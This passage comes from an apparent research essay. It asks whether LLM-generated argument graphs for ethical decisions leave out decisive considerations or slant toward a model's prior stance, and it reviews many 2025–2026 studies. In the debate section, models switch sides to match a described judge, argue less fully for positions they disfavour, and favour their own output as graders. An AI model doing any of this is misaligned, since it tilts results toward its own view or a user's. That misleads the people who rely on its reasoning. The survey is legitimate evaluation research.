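DF-QuAD lacks this protection because even a weak argument adds strength to its side. Suppose the model adds three irrelevant objections to telling the daughter and gives each a score of 0.1. The combined attack becomes 1 − 0.4 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.708, which exceeds the support of 0.7. The claim's final score is then just below 0.5, so the assistant now stays silent.

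### Could there be a final list?

If a list contained everything that can matter morally, one could check any set of arguments against it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy's influential argument from *holism about reasons* bears on whether such a list exists. Holism holds that a consideration that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may count the opposite way. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The humour may be a reason to make the remark, but if the remark is also offensive, the humour may be no reason at all. Other features of the situation can allow a consideration to count as a reason, or make a reason stronger or weaker.

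The same is true of the patient's request. It may carry no weight if he made it while confused by a fever, and more than usual if his daughter has overridden his choices before. Neither fact is by itself a reason to tell her or to keep quiet, so a list of reasons could omit both. *Particularists* such as Dancy conclude that morality doesn't depend on a set of principles, and on that view no finite list determines what will matter in a new case.

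*Generalists*, who think morality does rest on principles, reply that this doesn't follow from holism, because the way reasons vary with context may itself follow rules. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people could not reliably judge new cases unless the considerations that can serve as reasons were finite in number, and a finite number of defeaters and enablers affected them in regular ways. Critics answer that people gain knowledge in other fields without such principles. Some reasons also seem not to vary with context. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action.

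The generalists may well be right, but that is of limited help to the assistant's designer, because nobody has written out the full list of reasons, defeaters and enablers to check against. Richard Holton's version of moral principles shows what is still missing. He reads "lying is wrong" as "if an action is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong", where the added clause means that no other principle overrides this one, given the facts. Acting on a computed verdict requires a similar assumption that no argument missing from the set would override it.

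### Four substitutes

In practice, researchers need a *reference set*, a list of considerations against which to check the arguments, or some substitute for one.

One source of considerations is what people have argued in debates, surveys or online forums. Somebody thought each of these points worth making, which is some evidence that it matters. But such a record covers only the people who took part. It may contain no case like the patient's, and nobody may have raised the decisive point. Language models may also have contributed to the record. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which they were involved in up to 45 percent of survey submissions. A reference set partly written by models will tend to have the same gaps as the models.

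Experts can instead write a rubric for each case. For *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, philosophers wrote lists of criteria for moral dilemmas. Its guidelines cover more than missing reasons. A good response should also identify conflicts and important defeaters, state any assumption it needs, and avoid highlighting irrelevant factors.

Even these rubrics are incomplete. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had 11 models write rubrics for the same dilemmas and compared them with the philosophers' rubrics on 100 cases, chosen because the philosophers seemed to make the most points there that the models missed. They counted 2,542 instances of a philosopher's point missing from a model's rubric, and 5,748 instances of a model's point missing from the philosophers'. Many of the models' extra points are advice about how to reason, such as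 connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar accept that this may not count as moral consideration. On the substantive matters of consequences, duties and rights, and role obligations, the totals are close, with 1,330 points that only the philosophers had and 1,448 that only the models had.

The wording of a criterion can also make a response seem to omit something. Zhu and Lazar found that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should fit most good responses, and that rewriting those criteria raised the models' average score by 18 points.

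A checklist from an ethical theory takes less work because it can be reused for each case. W. D. Ross proposed several *prima facie duties*, such as keeping promises, gratitude and not harming others, each of which is binding unless it conflicts with a weightier duty. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles for medical ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Either list could prompt a model to include a neglected kind of reason. But the patient's request already covers autonomy, and the danger of missed doses covers beneficence. Adding a sentence each on non-maleficence and justice would complete the checklist, and the doctor's instruction would still be missing. Ross didn't claim that his list was complete, and he thought no principle without exceptions could settle what to do when duties conflict.

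Galatolo and colleagues try to make such lists less general. In their framework, the model starts from abstract values, such as loyalty, and works out what each one requires in the specific situation. This makes the checklist fit the case better, but it also means that the model writes part of the standard it has to meet.

Kilov and colleagues test models without lists of correct answers, on the premise that adding a morally irrelevant detail to a case shouldn't change which features a model identifies as morally relevant. They added distractions, such as an emotional story or an unrelated chat history, to 1,000 short cases and measured how similar the models' lists of features were with and without the distractions. The lists often changed in length but stayed similar in content.

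Stability of this kind doesn't show that the lists are complete. A model that always ignores the daughter's interests is perfectly stable, and Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that one producing the same generic answer every time would get a perfect score. Their measure also averages over features. Suppose a model lists ten features, and each has a match in a second list with a similarity of 0.86, about the best average in the study. If one match is removed and the closest remaining one scores 0.61, the typical level for unrelated cases, the average falls by only 0.025. That is within the ordinary variation between cases, even though the missing feature could be the decisive one.

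### When a model does the checking

Human review is slow, so researchers often use a second model to check whether the first has missed anything. They can trust the result only if they know that the second model is good at noticing what matters morally, which is the ability they are testing in the first. Kilov and colleagues compare this to "having the students mark each other's homework". If both models miss the same consideration, the check will not detect the omission.

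This circularity is a bigger problem for some tasks than for others. Deciding whether a text contains a point that a philosopher has already written down mostly takes reading comprehension, but finding a point that nobody has written down requires the sensitivity being tested. Zhu and Lazar used models for both kinds of task. To find points that only the philosophers or only a model had included, they used GPT-5.4 as the judge and a separate measure of text similarity as a check. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 11 models they compared. Its rubrics had 4.4 unique points for every one that was unique to the philosophers, while the next highest ratio was 2.9. GPT-5.4 may simply write longer rubrics, but a judge that favours its own points would produce the same pattern.

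A second model can still be useful because some of its answers are easy to check. If it flags the doctor's instruction as missing, a person can look in the medical record, add the argument and recompute the verdict. A person has no similar way to check an answer that nothing is missing. Debate records, expert rubrics and theoretical checklists can also expose a particular omission, but they can't establish that a set of arguments is complete.

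People can show that an omission was decisive without agreeing on its exact score. One person might give the doctor's instruction 0.9 and another 0.3, but both scores are well above the roughly 0.14 needed to reverse the verdict.

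## How much do models leave out?

The doctor's instruction is an invented example, so it doesn't show how often real models leave out something that matters. No one appears to have measured this in a system where a model writes arguments about an ethical decision and a formal semantics computes the verdict. Researchers have instead compared models' essays with newspaper debates, their moral advice with comments on Reddit, and their analyses of dilemmas with philosophers' marking criteria. Some of these studies report *coverage*, the share of a reference set that a model's output contains. Coverage ranges from about a third to almost nine tenths, and much of the variation comes from what the researchers asked the models to write.

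### What people argue in public debates

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by people and by models on the same contested questions. The human essays were 1,039 short ones from 195 debates in the *New York Times* series Room for Debate and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the *Boston Review*. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments in a debate substantially overlapped. On a sample of 100 pairs, it agreed with each of two human annotators 93 percent of the time.

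Given only the question, the five models mostly made the same argument. In the *Times* debates, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments matched no other writer's, compared with 3.4 percent for the models, with one representative argument each. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the neurotic pursuit of sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this. Others argued that advertising sustains the obsession, that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, or that purification rituals are a search for the sacred.

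The 3.4 percent measures how much the models resemble one another, while a second experiment better measures how much they omit. Kim and colleagues asked each model for as many essays as there had been human writers, and told it to vary its central claims as widely as possible. Each model covered between 50 percent (Claude) and 55 percent (Gemini) of the distinct human main arguments. All five together covered 73.9 percent, less than five independent attempts would have, because the models tend to find the same arguments. In the *Boston Review* forums, the combined figure was 63.1 percent.

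The models mostly missed arguments that only one writer had made. Together, they recovered 98.1 percent of the arguments that several writers shared and 67.8 percent of those from a single writer. These rates and the overall rate of 73.9 percent imply that about four in five distinct arguments came from a single writer, and that such arguments account for nearly all the misses. Kim and colleagues read through the results and found that the models reliably produced broad, direct answers to the question. The arguments they missed more often involved a specific example, a narrow proposal or a framing peculiar to the writer.

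Models may cover only half of what people said, but people don't cover one another's arguments well either. Kim and colleagues do not make this comparison, though their figures allow a rough one. They computed the 65.3 percent on samples of up to five essays per debate, so a given writer's main argument appeared in the essays of up to four others only about 35 percent of the time. One model asked for a varied set of essays did better. The two figures count slightly different things, and the editors who invited the writers presumably wanted them to disagree, which would make their essays more varied than those of five people picked at random. Still, a designer who replaced the model with a few people would not get a complete list of arguments.

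The models also produced arguments that none of the writers had made. These made up between 40 and 52 percent of a model's main arguments in the *Times* debates when it tried for variety. Some may be good points that the writers overlooked and some may be filler, but the study didn't measure quality, so we can't tell which are which.

An argument graph with several layers also needs supporting points and rebuttals, and the models' range was even narrower here. In 16 debates, all the models and enough people gave the same main argument to compare how they supported it. Of the people's supporting points, 41.0 percent were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models'. Asking the models for variety raised their figure to 22.9 percent. When Kim and colleagues also gave each model a particular writer's main argument, biography and tone, and asked it to write from that person's perspective,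 the average across different assigned writers was 18.4 percent.

The kind of content also differed. People cited what happened in Hurricane Sandy or called for bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic, while models cited unnamed research or recommended that crime laboratories be independent of the police. In the patient's case, a model that argued this way would write that patients sometimes have legitimate reasons for stopping a drug. That is a much weaker objection to "missed doses endanger him" than the fact that his doctor told him to stop.

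Even when a rare argument gets into the graph, it may get a lower base score than a common one. Kim and colleagues ran six automatic evaluators on essays from the same debates, including reward models trained on human preferences and a language model that graded the quality of arguments. All six tended to prefer essays whose main argument someone else had also made. Among the human essays, this happened in 59 to 75 percent of the debates, although the lowest figure was not statistically significant. A model that assigns base scores would put rare arguments lower if it had the same preference. The study doesn't rule out that the common arguments are better, in which case the lower scores would not be a fault.

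### Which values the reasons appeal to

Different arguments can appeal to the same value, so a count of distinct arguments might exaggerate what models leave out. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) counted values instead. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, along with an average of 32 human verdicts per dilemma and the reasons for them. To keep models from recalling the forum, they had a model rewrite the posts and kept only those it no longer recognised. They then asked ten models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, for the same number of verdicts and reasons, and sorted the values in the human and model reasons into 60 categories.

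The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6 percent of their value mentions, compared with 35.2 percent for the ten that people mentioned most. Nine values were on both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions, about four times its share among people. The 50 values outside each top ten averaged about 1.3 percent of mentions each for people and less than 0.4 percent for models. The models neglected child welfare and inclusivity, among other values.

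In a value-based framework, if no argument in the graph promotes child welfare, a user who ranks child welfare first gets the same verdict as one who ranks it last.

The gap between models and people was widest on the dilemmas that people disagreed about most, which are also the ones where someone is most likely to want advice. But part of the gap comes from the study's design. The human reasons came from 32 people with different lives, while querying one model 32 times is closer to asking the same person repeatedly. A model can also mention a value rarely across all the dilemmas but still include it where it matters. And the human reasons came from one English-speaking forum, whose users are unusually willing to judge strangers.

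Models can use the neglected values when prompted to. Russo and colleagues counted how often people appeal to each value in a given kind of dilemma and drew short value profiles from these frequencies, such as three values with weights. They then asked a model to judge the case using one profile at a time. The ten most common values made up 51.3 percent of mentions, down from 81.6 percent without the profiles. The verdicts also moved closer to people's. Without the profiles, the share of answers calling the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by 22 percentage points on average, even when several models were pooled. With them, the difference was 8 points.

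The improvement in verdicts carried over fairly well to 300 new dilemmas, where the gap fell from 24 points to 11. Diversity improved less, from 0.47 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 means a set of reasons draws equally on all 60 values. People scored 0.55. Russo and colleagues also merged several profiles into a single answer, the form a user would see. In a test, 100 participants preferred these answers to the ordinary ones 51.6 percent of the time, and found them more pluralistic and about equally clear.

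Profiles like these would be an easy way for an argument pipeline to get reasons that the model can produce but seldom does. They would not have helped the patient, because the doctor's instruction is a fact about the case and doesn't appeal to any unusual value. A model could mention all 60 values and still leave the instruction out.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, found that generated debates drew on slightly more values than human ones. They took one human debate on each of 60 topics from a corpus of Chinese debating competitions and had five systems, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a system built for debating, produce debates on the same topics. They then classified the premises by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition and benevolence. The human debates drew on an average of 4.9 of the ten values,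 and the generated ones on 5.4 to 5.6. But the emphasis differed, and a generated debate typically shared only about two of its three most prominent values with the human debate on the same topic.

Each speech in the generated debates also covered more values. Li and colleagues had 120 judges from university debating teams rate the debates without knowing who or what had produced them. The judges rated GPT-5.4's debates highest for the clarity of their values and the human debates highest for focus.

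The two studies can be reconciled. In Schwartz's scheme, universalism covers equality, justice, human rights and the environment, so an appeal to fairness alone counts as universalism. Russo and colleagues' finer categories can show that a model keeps returning to the same part of that range. The formats also differ, since a debate makes the model argue both sides at length, while a verdict on a Reddit post needs only a reason or two. Li and colleagues also compared each generated debate with a single human debate, whereas Russo and colleagues used a crowd for comparison. Models probably reach most broad kinds of moral concern but use the more specific ones much less than a group of people would.

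### Essays and lists

The writer of an essay or brief verdict may think of a point but leave it out as less important, so these short pieces can make writers look more ignorant than they are. The studies that use philosophers' rubrics show how large this effect can be.

For *MoReBench*, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. More than a third of the criteria concern whether a response identifies the relevant considerations and assumptions. Across 14 models from 2025, the reasoning traces met from 32 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 69 percent (Qwen3-235B) of these criteria. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health assistance, one model failed to consider the patients.

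The benchmark provides a partial human comparison for those figures. Eleven expert philosophers wrote arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas, and the arguments they intended to be high quality averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 overall, where 1 is a perfect score. Five hundred words is too few to meet every criterion in a rubric of 20 or more, and a writer who has to defend a conclusion will use much of that space to do so.

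Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the philosophers' task of writing the rubric. On 100 of the dilemmas, they used the benchmark's judge model to check how much of the human rubric appeared in each model's rubric, giving more weight to important criteria. They compared this with the score for that model's ordinary written answer.

| Model | Written answer (%) | List of criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|
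| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

Every model did much better with a list. LLaMA 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, is very weak by current standards, yet its lists captured nearly as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge. But the judge may also have been too lenient, counting a general remark about harm as a match for a philosopher's point about a particular harm. If so, the true coverage is lower for all the models, and the test is a poor measure of how they compare on the harder points.

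Taken at face value, 89 percent is high, but a typical case has 23 criteria, so a list at that level still lacks two or three. Zhu and Lazar also compared the points that only the philosophers or only the models had raised, which gives some idea of what is missing. Among these points, the philosophers more often raised effects on careers or reputations, effects on institutions and the public, and general duties, while the models more often raised deception, dignity and humiliation. This suggests that the models more often leave out what would happen to whom in the particular case, which fits what Kim and colleagues saw in the newspaper debates.

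*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a poor score can be mistaken for an omission. The test used arguments from three encyclopedia articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. It gave models either the premises and asked for the conclusion, or the conclusion and asked for the premises. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, which combines *recall* (the share of the reference claims that the model found) with *precision* (the share of the model's own claims that matched a reference claim).

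Kierans and colleagues read one model's reasoning and found that it was listing too many conclusions, or splitting a claim in two so that neither half matched. They found no sign that it was refusing the task. When they withheld the source passage, Claude Opus 4.5 left out few conclusions (recall 0.80) but added many (precision 0.34).

Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to look for raised its score on premises from 0.51 to 0.66. All five models in the follow-up scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with the best prompt for each, but this overstates the gain because Kierans and colleagues picked the prompts after seeing the results. Using a single improved prompt for every model raised the average from 0.51 to 0.58. There is no human baseline, and one model wrote all the reference arguments, so even the corrected scores are weak evidence of how complete a model's moral reasoning is.

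A pipeline designer should therefore ask the model for a list of considerations first and build the arguments from it. Asking for one argument on each side makes the essay's problem worse, because the model must leave out nearly everything it could have said. But a long list can also cause errors. Under DF-QuAD, each weak or redundant item adds strength to its side, so the listing habit that lowered precision in the reconstruction test could push a verdict the wrong way. A person or a program has to prune the list, which again means choosing what to leave out.

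### Finding what matters in a messy case

In all the tests so far, the model receives a tidy description with most of what matters already picked out. The home-care assistant would instead have to find the doctor's instruction among medical records, messages and months of conversation.

In the first experiment in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), six models from 2024 and early 2025 and a group of lay people answered questions about 12 published vignettes, including which features were morally relevant. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one. On identifying relevant features, four models beat the lay people and the other two tied with them. The margins were modest. Raters would prefer the four winning models' answers to the human answers about 53 to 58 percent of the time.

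In their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded language and embedded the morally relevant features among irrelevant details. Three of the six models were significantly worse than lay people at identifying those features. Raters would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human answer about 41 percent of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash's about 45 percent and DeepSeek V3's about 47 percent. The other three models tied with the lay people, as did a group of professional philosophers.

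Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did significantly worse than the lay people at weighting the features they had found. No model did worse than the lay people at attaching reasons to the features or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than them at noticing what further information would help. This pattern is awkward for an argumentation system, because the semantics takes over the step from reasons to a conclusion, where the models did no worse than the lay people. In a design like ArgLLM, the model still has to find the considerations and score them.

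The evidence is limited, however. Each experiment used only 12 stories, all about relations between people. For each story, the researchers chose the best of several human answers but used each model's first answer, which favours the humans. The raters judged which answer was better rather than what each had left out, so style may have influenced them.

Results from MORPH-1K, the 2026 benchmark by Kilov and colleagues described earlier, suggest the opposite. It tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Despite the distractions, their lists of relevant features had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86 to the lists for the undisturbed case, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated cases. The measure can detect failure, since a model with only half a billion parameters fell to about the level of unrelated cases in several conditions.

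Newer models may well be better at this, but their test cases may also have been easier. The 2025 experiment removed morally loaded words. For MORPH-1K, GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a filter required a high proportion of such words and favoured the clearest examples of each moral theme. The added noise surrounds these cues without removing them, so a story in which someone "betrays" a friend remains easy to read correctly in the middle of an irrelevant chat. Testing the newer models on the 2025 stories would help separate better models from easier cases, but nobody has published such results.

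A stable list can still be incomplete, which is why Kilov and colleagues call invariance necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity. The argument from MORPH-1K depends on the assumption that the models already find the right features in the undisturbed cases, which is based on earlier comparisons with people, such as the 12 vignettes of 2025. Stable omission occurred in the cleanliness debate, where five models from five companies gave the same answer and left out most of what the nine writers had argued.

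### Would the missing points change the verdict?

Much of the disagreement between these studies arises because they measure different things, so both the pessimistic and the optimistic results can be right. The pessimistic results come mainly from what models write unprompted or when space is limited, and the optimistic ones from what they write when asked for everything relevant in a clearly described case. Current models seem to know most of the considerations an informed person would raise about such a case, but to use only a small and predictable part of them unless the prompt asks for more. It is less clear whether they can pick out the relevant facts from a disorganized record, which is the more important ability for the home-care assistant.

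Coverage doesn't measure how often verdicts are wrong, because it counts all considerations equally. Some of what the models missed would hardly change anything. For example, one writer in the cleanliness debate argued that true grace comes from accepting life's messiness, which a graph about hygiene probably doesn't need. A missing argument is also harmless if it supports the side that has already won, or if the graph contains a good answer to it. The models almost never missed the most obvious reasons, which people usually agree on.

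Coverage of 90 percent is less reassuring when a case depends on a particular fact. The models' omissions are concentrated among points that only one person made, and those points are more often specific. A decisive consideration can easily be one of them, because the person who raises it may be the only one who knows it. The same coverage would be more reassuring if the models had missed arguments at random.

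A researcher could test the effect of missing arguments by taking the human points that a model's argument set lacks, adding them to the graph one at a time and in combination, and recomputing the verdict. None of these studies did that or used a formal semantics, so their results don't show whether a model that covers half of the human arguments gets more verdicts wrong than one that covers nine tenths. In the patient's case, a set of only three arguments gives the right answer if it includes the doctor's instruction, while a set of twenty that omits it could still give the wrong one.

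## Do models argue better for the side they already favour?

Coverage studies count a point as present whether the model made it well or badly. An argument set could therefore include every point that matters and still favour one option because the model argued for it more skilfully. That option would presumably be the one that matches the model's *prior stance*, the answer it gives consistently before anyone asks it to argue. No one appears to have tested whether this happens in a system that computes verdicts from an argument graph, so the evidence comes from debates between models, spoken conversations with people, and studies of models as graders.

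### Four debaters and 145 questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They studied AI debate, a proposal for supervising advanced models in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Earlier experiments gave one debater the wrong answer to a factual question to defend and treated that as lying, but a debater that believes the wrong answer isn't lying. Carro and colleagues therefore used questions with no agreed answer, and first recorded which side each model favoured.

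The researchers collected 300 questions. Most were moral dilemmas, and 50 were contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered every question five times, with neutral answers forbidden, and the researchers took each model's most common answer as its stance. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer. This left 145 questions, so at least one model lacked a stable stance on more than half of the original set. The results therefore apply to questions on which all four models had a stable stance, and the patient's case may not be one of them.

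The models then argued in three formats, with three turns each. In *simultaneous* debates, both debaters write at once and see only the earlier rounds. In *sequential* debates, the second debater also reads what the first has just written. In *consultancy*, a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective and decide which stance was right.

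Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time. They treated each model as two players, one arguing for its prior stance and one arguing against it. All four models had higher ratings and won more consultancies when they argued for their prior stance.

A second test gave the opposite result. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of the same question, and was not told that model's stance. For all four models, it tended to pick the argument *against* the model's stance as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

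### Winning and writing well

Both results can hold because the two judges answered different questions. Haiku judged which answer was right and GPT-5-chat judged which argument was better written, so a side can have the better-written argument and still lose. Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with people, who find lying demanding and tend to tell longer, more elaborate stories when they lie, but the researchers doubt that this applies to models. A simpler explanation is that the less plausible side needs more argument. One of their scenarios asks whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have. The case for honesty takes a sentence, while the case for lying needs examples and a good deal of explanation.

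The persuasiveness result has a more serious problem. One model can argue for its own stance while the other argues against its own only if both hold the same stance. If they disagree, either both argue for what they favour or neither does. Every debate that directly compares the two roles therefore sets the answer both models favour against the answer both reject. The model arguing for its own stance wins whenever the judge picks the favoured answer, and the judge, Haiku, is a model of the same generation that may have favoured that answer from the start.

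When a question was repeated, Haiku chose the same answer 84.5 percent of the time in simultaneous debates, 85.9 percent in sequential ones and 77.7 percent in consultancy, no matter who was arguing. Carro and colleagues infer that Haiku's own beliefs substantially influenced its choices. Suppose the models argued both sides equally well, and Haiku's usual answer matched the debaters' shared stance on 80 percent of the questions. The side the debaters favoured would still win about 71 percent of simultaneous debates (0.8 × 0.845 + 0.2 × 0.155).

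This objection applies less to the comparison of written arguments. If GPT-5-chat shared the common stance and this affected its ratings, it should have rated the arguments for that stance higher, but it rated the opposing arguments higher. It could still have given higher ratings for length or the appearance of evidence.

The wording of the scoring prompt might determine which side the base scores favour. A model that scores how convincing an argument is would tend to favour its own side, while one that scores clarity and evidence would tend to favour the other. Either tendency could change the assistant's verdict, because moving the two scores by a little over 0.05 each, in opposite directions, reverses their order. ArgLLM uses a single overall score, so nobody could tell whether the model had scored how convincing the argument was or its clarity and evidence.

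Besides the model's own stance, the order of the arguments can bias the outcome. In sequential debates, the second debater won far more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models. A pipeline that generates the support first and shows it to the model before asking for the attack might give the attack the same advantage. Generating the two separately avoids this.

When Carro and colleagues described a judge who disagreed with a model's stance and asked the model to choose a side to defend, it often switched to the judge's side, but it rarely switched without the description. So if the assistant's prompt mentions that the daughter set the system up and likes to know everything, the arguments may favour her views instead of the model's.

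No one appears to have repeated the comparison by prior stance with newer models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater, but on factual questions, and they studied the judges' prior beliefs instead of the debaters'. They required each debater to keep to a consistent line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position. A model that drifted like this when writing a set of arguments would concede most of the point in its objection.

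### When people listen

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion in spoken conversations by asking people for their opinions before and after, so its measure doesn't depend on a model judge. The researchers asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of them then talked with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes and answered again. The researchers either gave the model no stance, told it to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, or told it to maintain that feminism had gone too far, but they did not tell it to persuade anyone. A control group only recorded their own views.

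Compared with the control group, people who heard the "not far enough" case moved 0.96 points towards that view, while those who heard the "too far" case moved only 0.38 points towards theirs. When the model had no assigned stance, it still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", which suggests that it already leaned that way.

The effects of the two assigned stances are 1.34 points apart, and their midpoint is 0.29 points towards "not far enough", close to the effect of the model with no stance. These figures are consistent with the instruction moving people by about 0.67 points in either direction and the model's own tendency adding about 0.3 points towards the side it favoured. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out other patterns, but if this one is right, the instruction to take a side did not remove the tendency.

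Frantzi and colleagues used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to code the transcripts for rhetorical techniques. Its codes matched a human coder's about 92 percent of the time on a test sample. GPT-4o argued differently for the two sides. It introduced evidence in 98 percent of the "not far enough" conversations and 88 percent of the "too far" ones. When arguing "too far", it hedged in 89 percent of conversations, compared with 56 to 66 percent in the other conditions, and changed the subject about twice as often. The largest difference was in how it treated people who disagreed with it. It engaged with the reasons of 82.7 percent of them when arguing for the side it favoured, but only 24.5 percent when arguing for the other side.

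Participants nevertheless found the conversations about equally persuasive. This suggests that a reviewer reading the arguments may not be able to tell whether the model put equal effort into both sides.

The study covers one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Frantzi and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for "too far", which would have made that case hard for any speaker to argue.

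### Models as graders

A model can rate a fair set of arguments in a biased way. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, mostly small ones, the materials from four experiments on political opinion. In two of the experiments, participants rated the strength of arguments for and against a policy on a scale from 1 to 7.

In one, the original researchers had deliberately written strong and weak arguments about oil drilling and an immigration bill. Only two models clearly told strong from weak on drilling, and only one did on immigration. In the other, the arguments stayed the same while the surrounding text changed, such as which party endorsed the policy. For most models, the gap between the two sides' ratings varied considerably. Each result averages dozens of responses, so having a model score an argument repeatedly under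 the same prompt would not remove this kind of error.

Pate and colleagues checked whether a model's support for a policy rose and fell with its ratings of the arguments. For people, the two were closely related, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 in the two experiments. For models, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in one experiment and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the other. People may have followed the better arguments or rated the arguments to suit their opinions. Either way, the models' ratings were less closely tied to their opinions, which is mild evidence against the idea that models rate arguments higher because they agree with them. But the correlations compare averages across experimental conditions, so they would not reveal a model that overrated one side by the same amount in every condition.

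A model may also favour its own work when grading, a tendency researchers call self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model may rate its own text above another's simply because that text is better. A convincing test would use pairs in which people had already judged the other text to be better.

According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce models' preference for their own output and can strengthen it. But this preference was slight in Garg's *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026), which compared judges trained to have different characters. A judge's character changed its scores for identical stories, but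 judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family.

In a pipeline like ArgLLM, self-preference may do little harm while the same model writes both sides. Raising both of the assistant's scores by 0.1, for example, doesn't change the verdict. The bias matters once somebody else contributes. If the patient's doctor adds her instruction to the graph, the model may score it too low because it is the only argument the model didn't write. In this case any score above about 0.14 reverses the verdict, so only a very low score would prevent the reversal. In a closer case, a smaller bias could be enough.

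*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels showing who wrote an argument bias model judges. Hiding the source could reduce this bias, but it would also hide part of the evidence. For example, the fact that a doctor gave an instruction is a good reason to believe it.

### Where a stance can enter

A prior stance can affect an argument pipeline in at least five places.

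The first is the choice of arguments. In the voice study, GPT-4o rarely engaged with opponents' reasons when arguing for the side it disfavoured. An argument graph with the same problem would be missing attacks on the favoured side's arguments. A prompt that asks for rebuttals may prevent this.

The number of arguments is easier to control. ArgLLM's designer can require equal numbers for and against, but a model without that requirement can give more arguments for one side. None of these studies counted how many arguments a model gives for each side when the number isn't fixed.

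Scoring is the third place where a model's stance could affect the result, and labelling arguments as attacks or supports is the fourth. Suppose the model writes "his daughter will be upset when she finds out" and gives it a score of 0.4. The sentence could be an objection to telling her, or a reason to tell her now, before she finds out some other way. If the model labels it an attack, the combined attack is 0.76, the claim "tell her" ends at 0.47 and the assistant stays silent. If the model labels it a support, the claim ends at 0.61 and the assistant tells her. None of the experiments above tested whether models label arguments in ways that favour their stance.

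A model's prior stance enters the calculation most directly through the claim's starting score, which in Qnt-Arg is a model's estimate of the answer. If the same stance has also influenced the arguments and their scores, the system counts it twice. Asking for the estimate first might make this worse, since the model could then write arguments to fit an answer it has already given. Henselmans and colleagues' finding that models justify a verdict differently from how they reached it makes this plausible, but nobody seems to have tested whether the order of the prompts changes the balance of the arguments.

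Small biases at different stages add up. Suppose the model leans slightly towards silence. It starts the claim at 0.48 instead of 0.5, scores the danger at 0.68 and the request at 0.62, and adds a weak objection worth 0.1. Any one or two of these changes would leave the verdict at "tell her", but with all three the claim ends at about 0.49 and the assistant stays silent. An auditor who checked each stage separately would find nothing that changed the verdict on its own.

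### Merit or slant?

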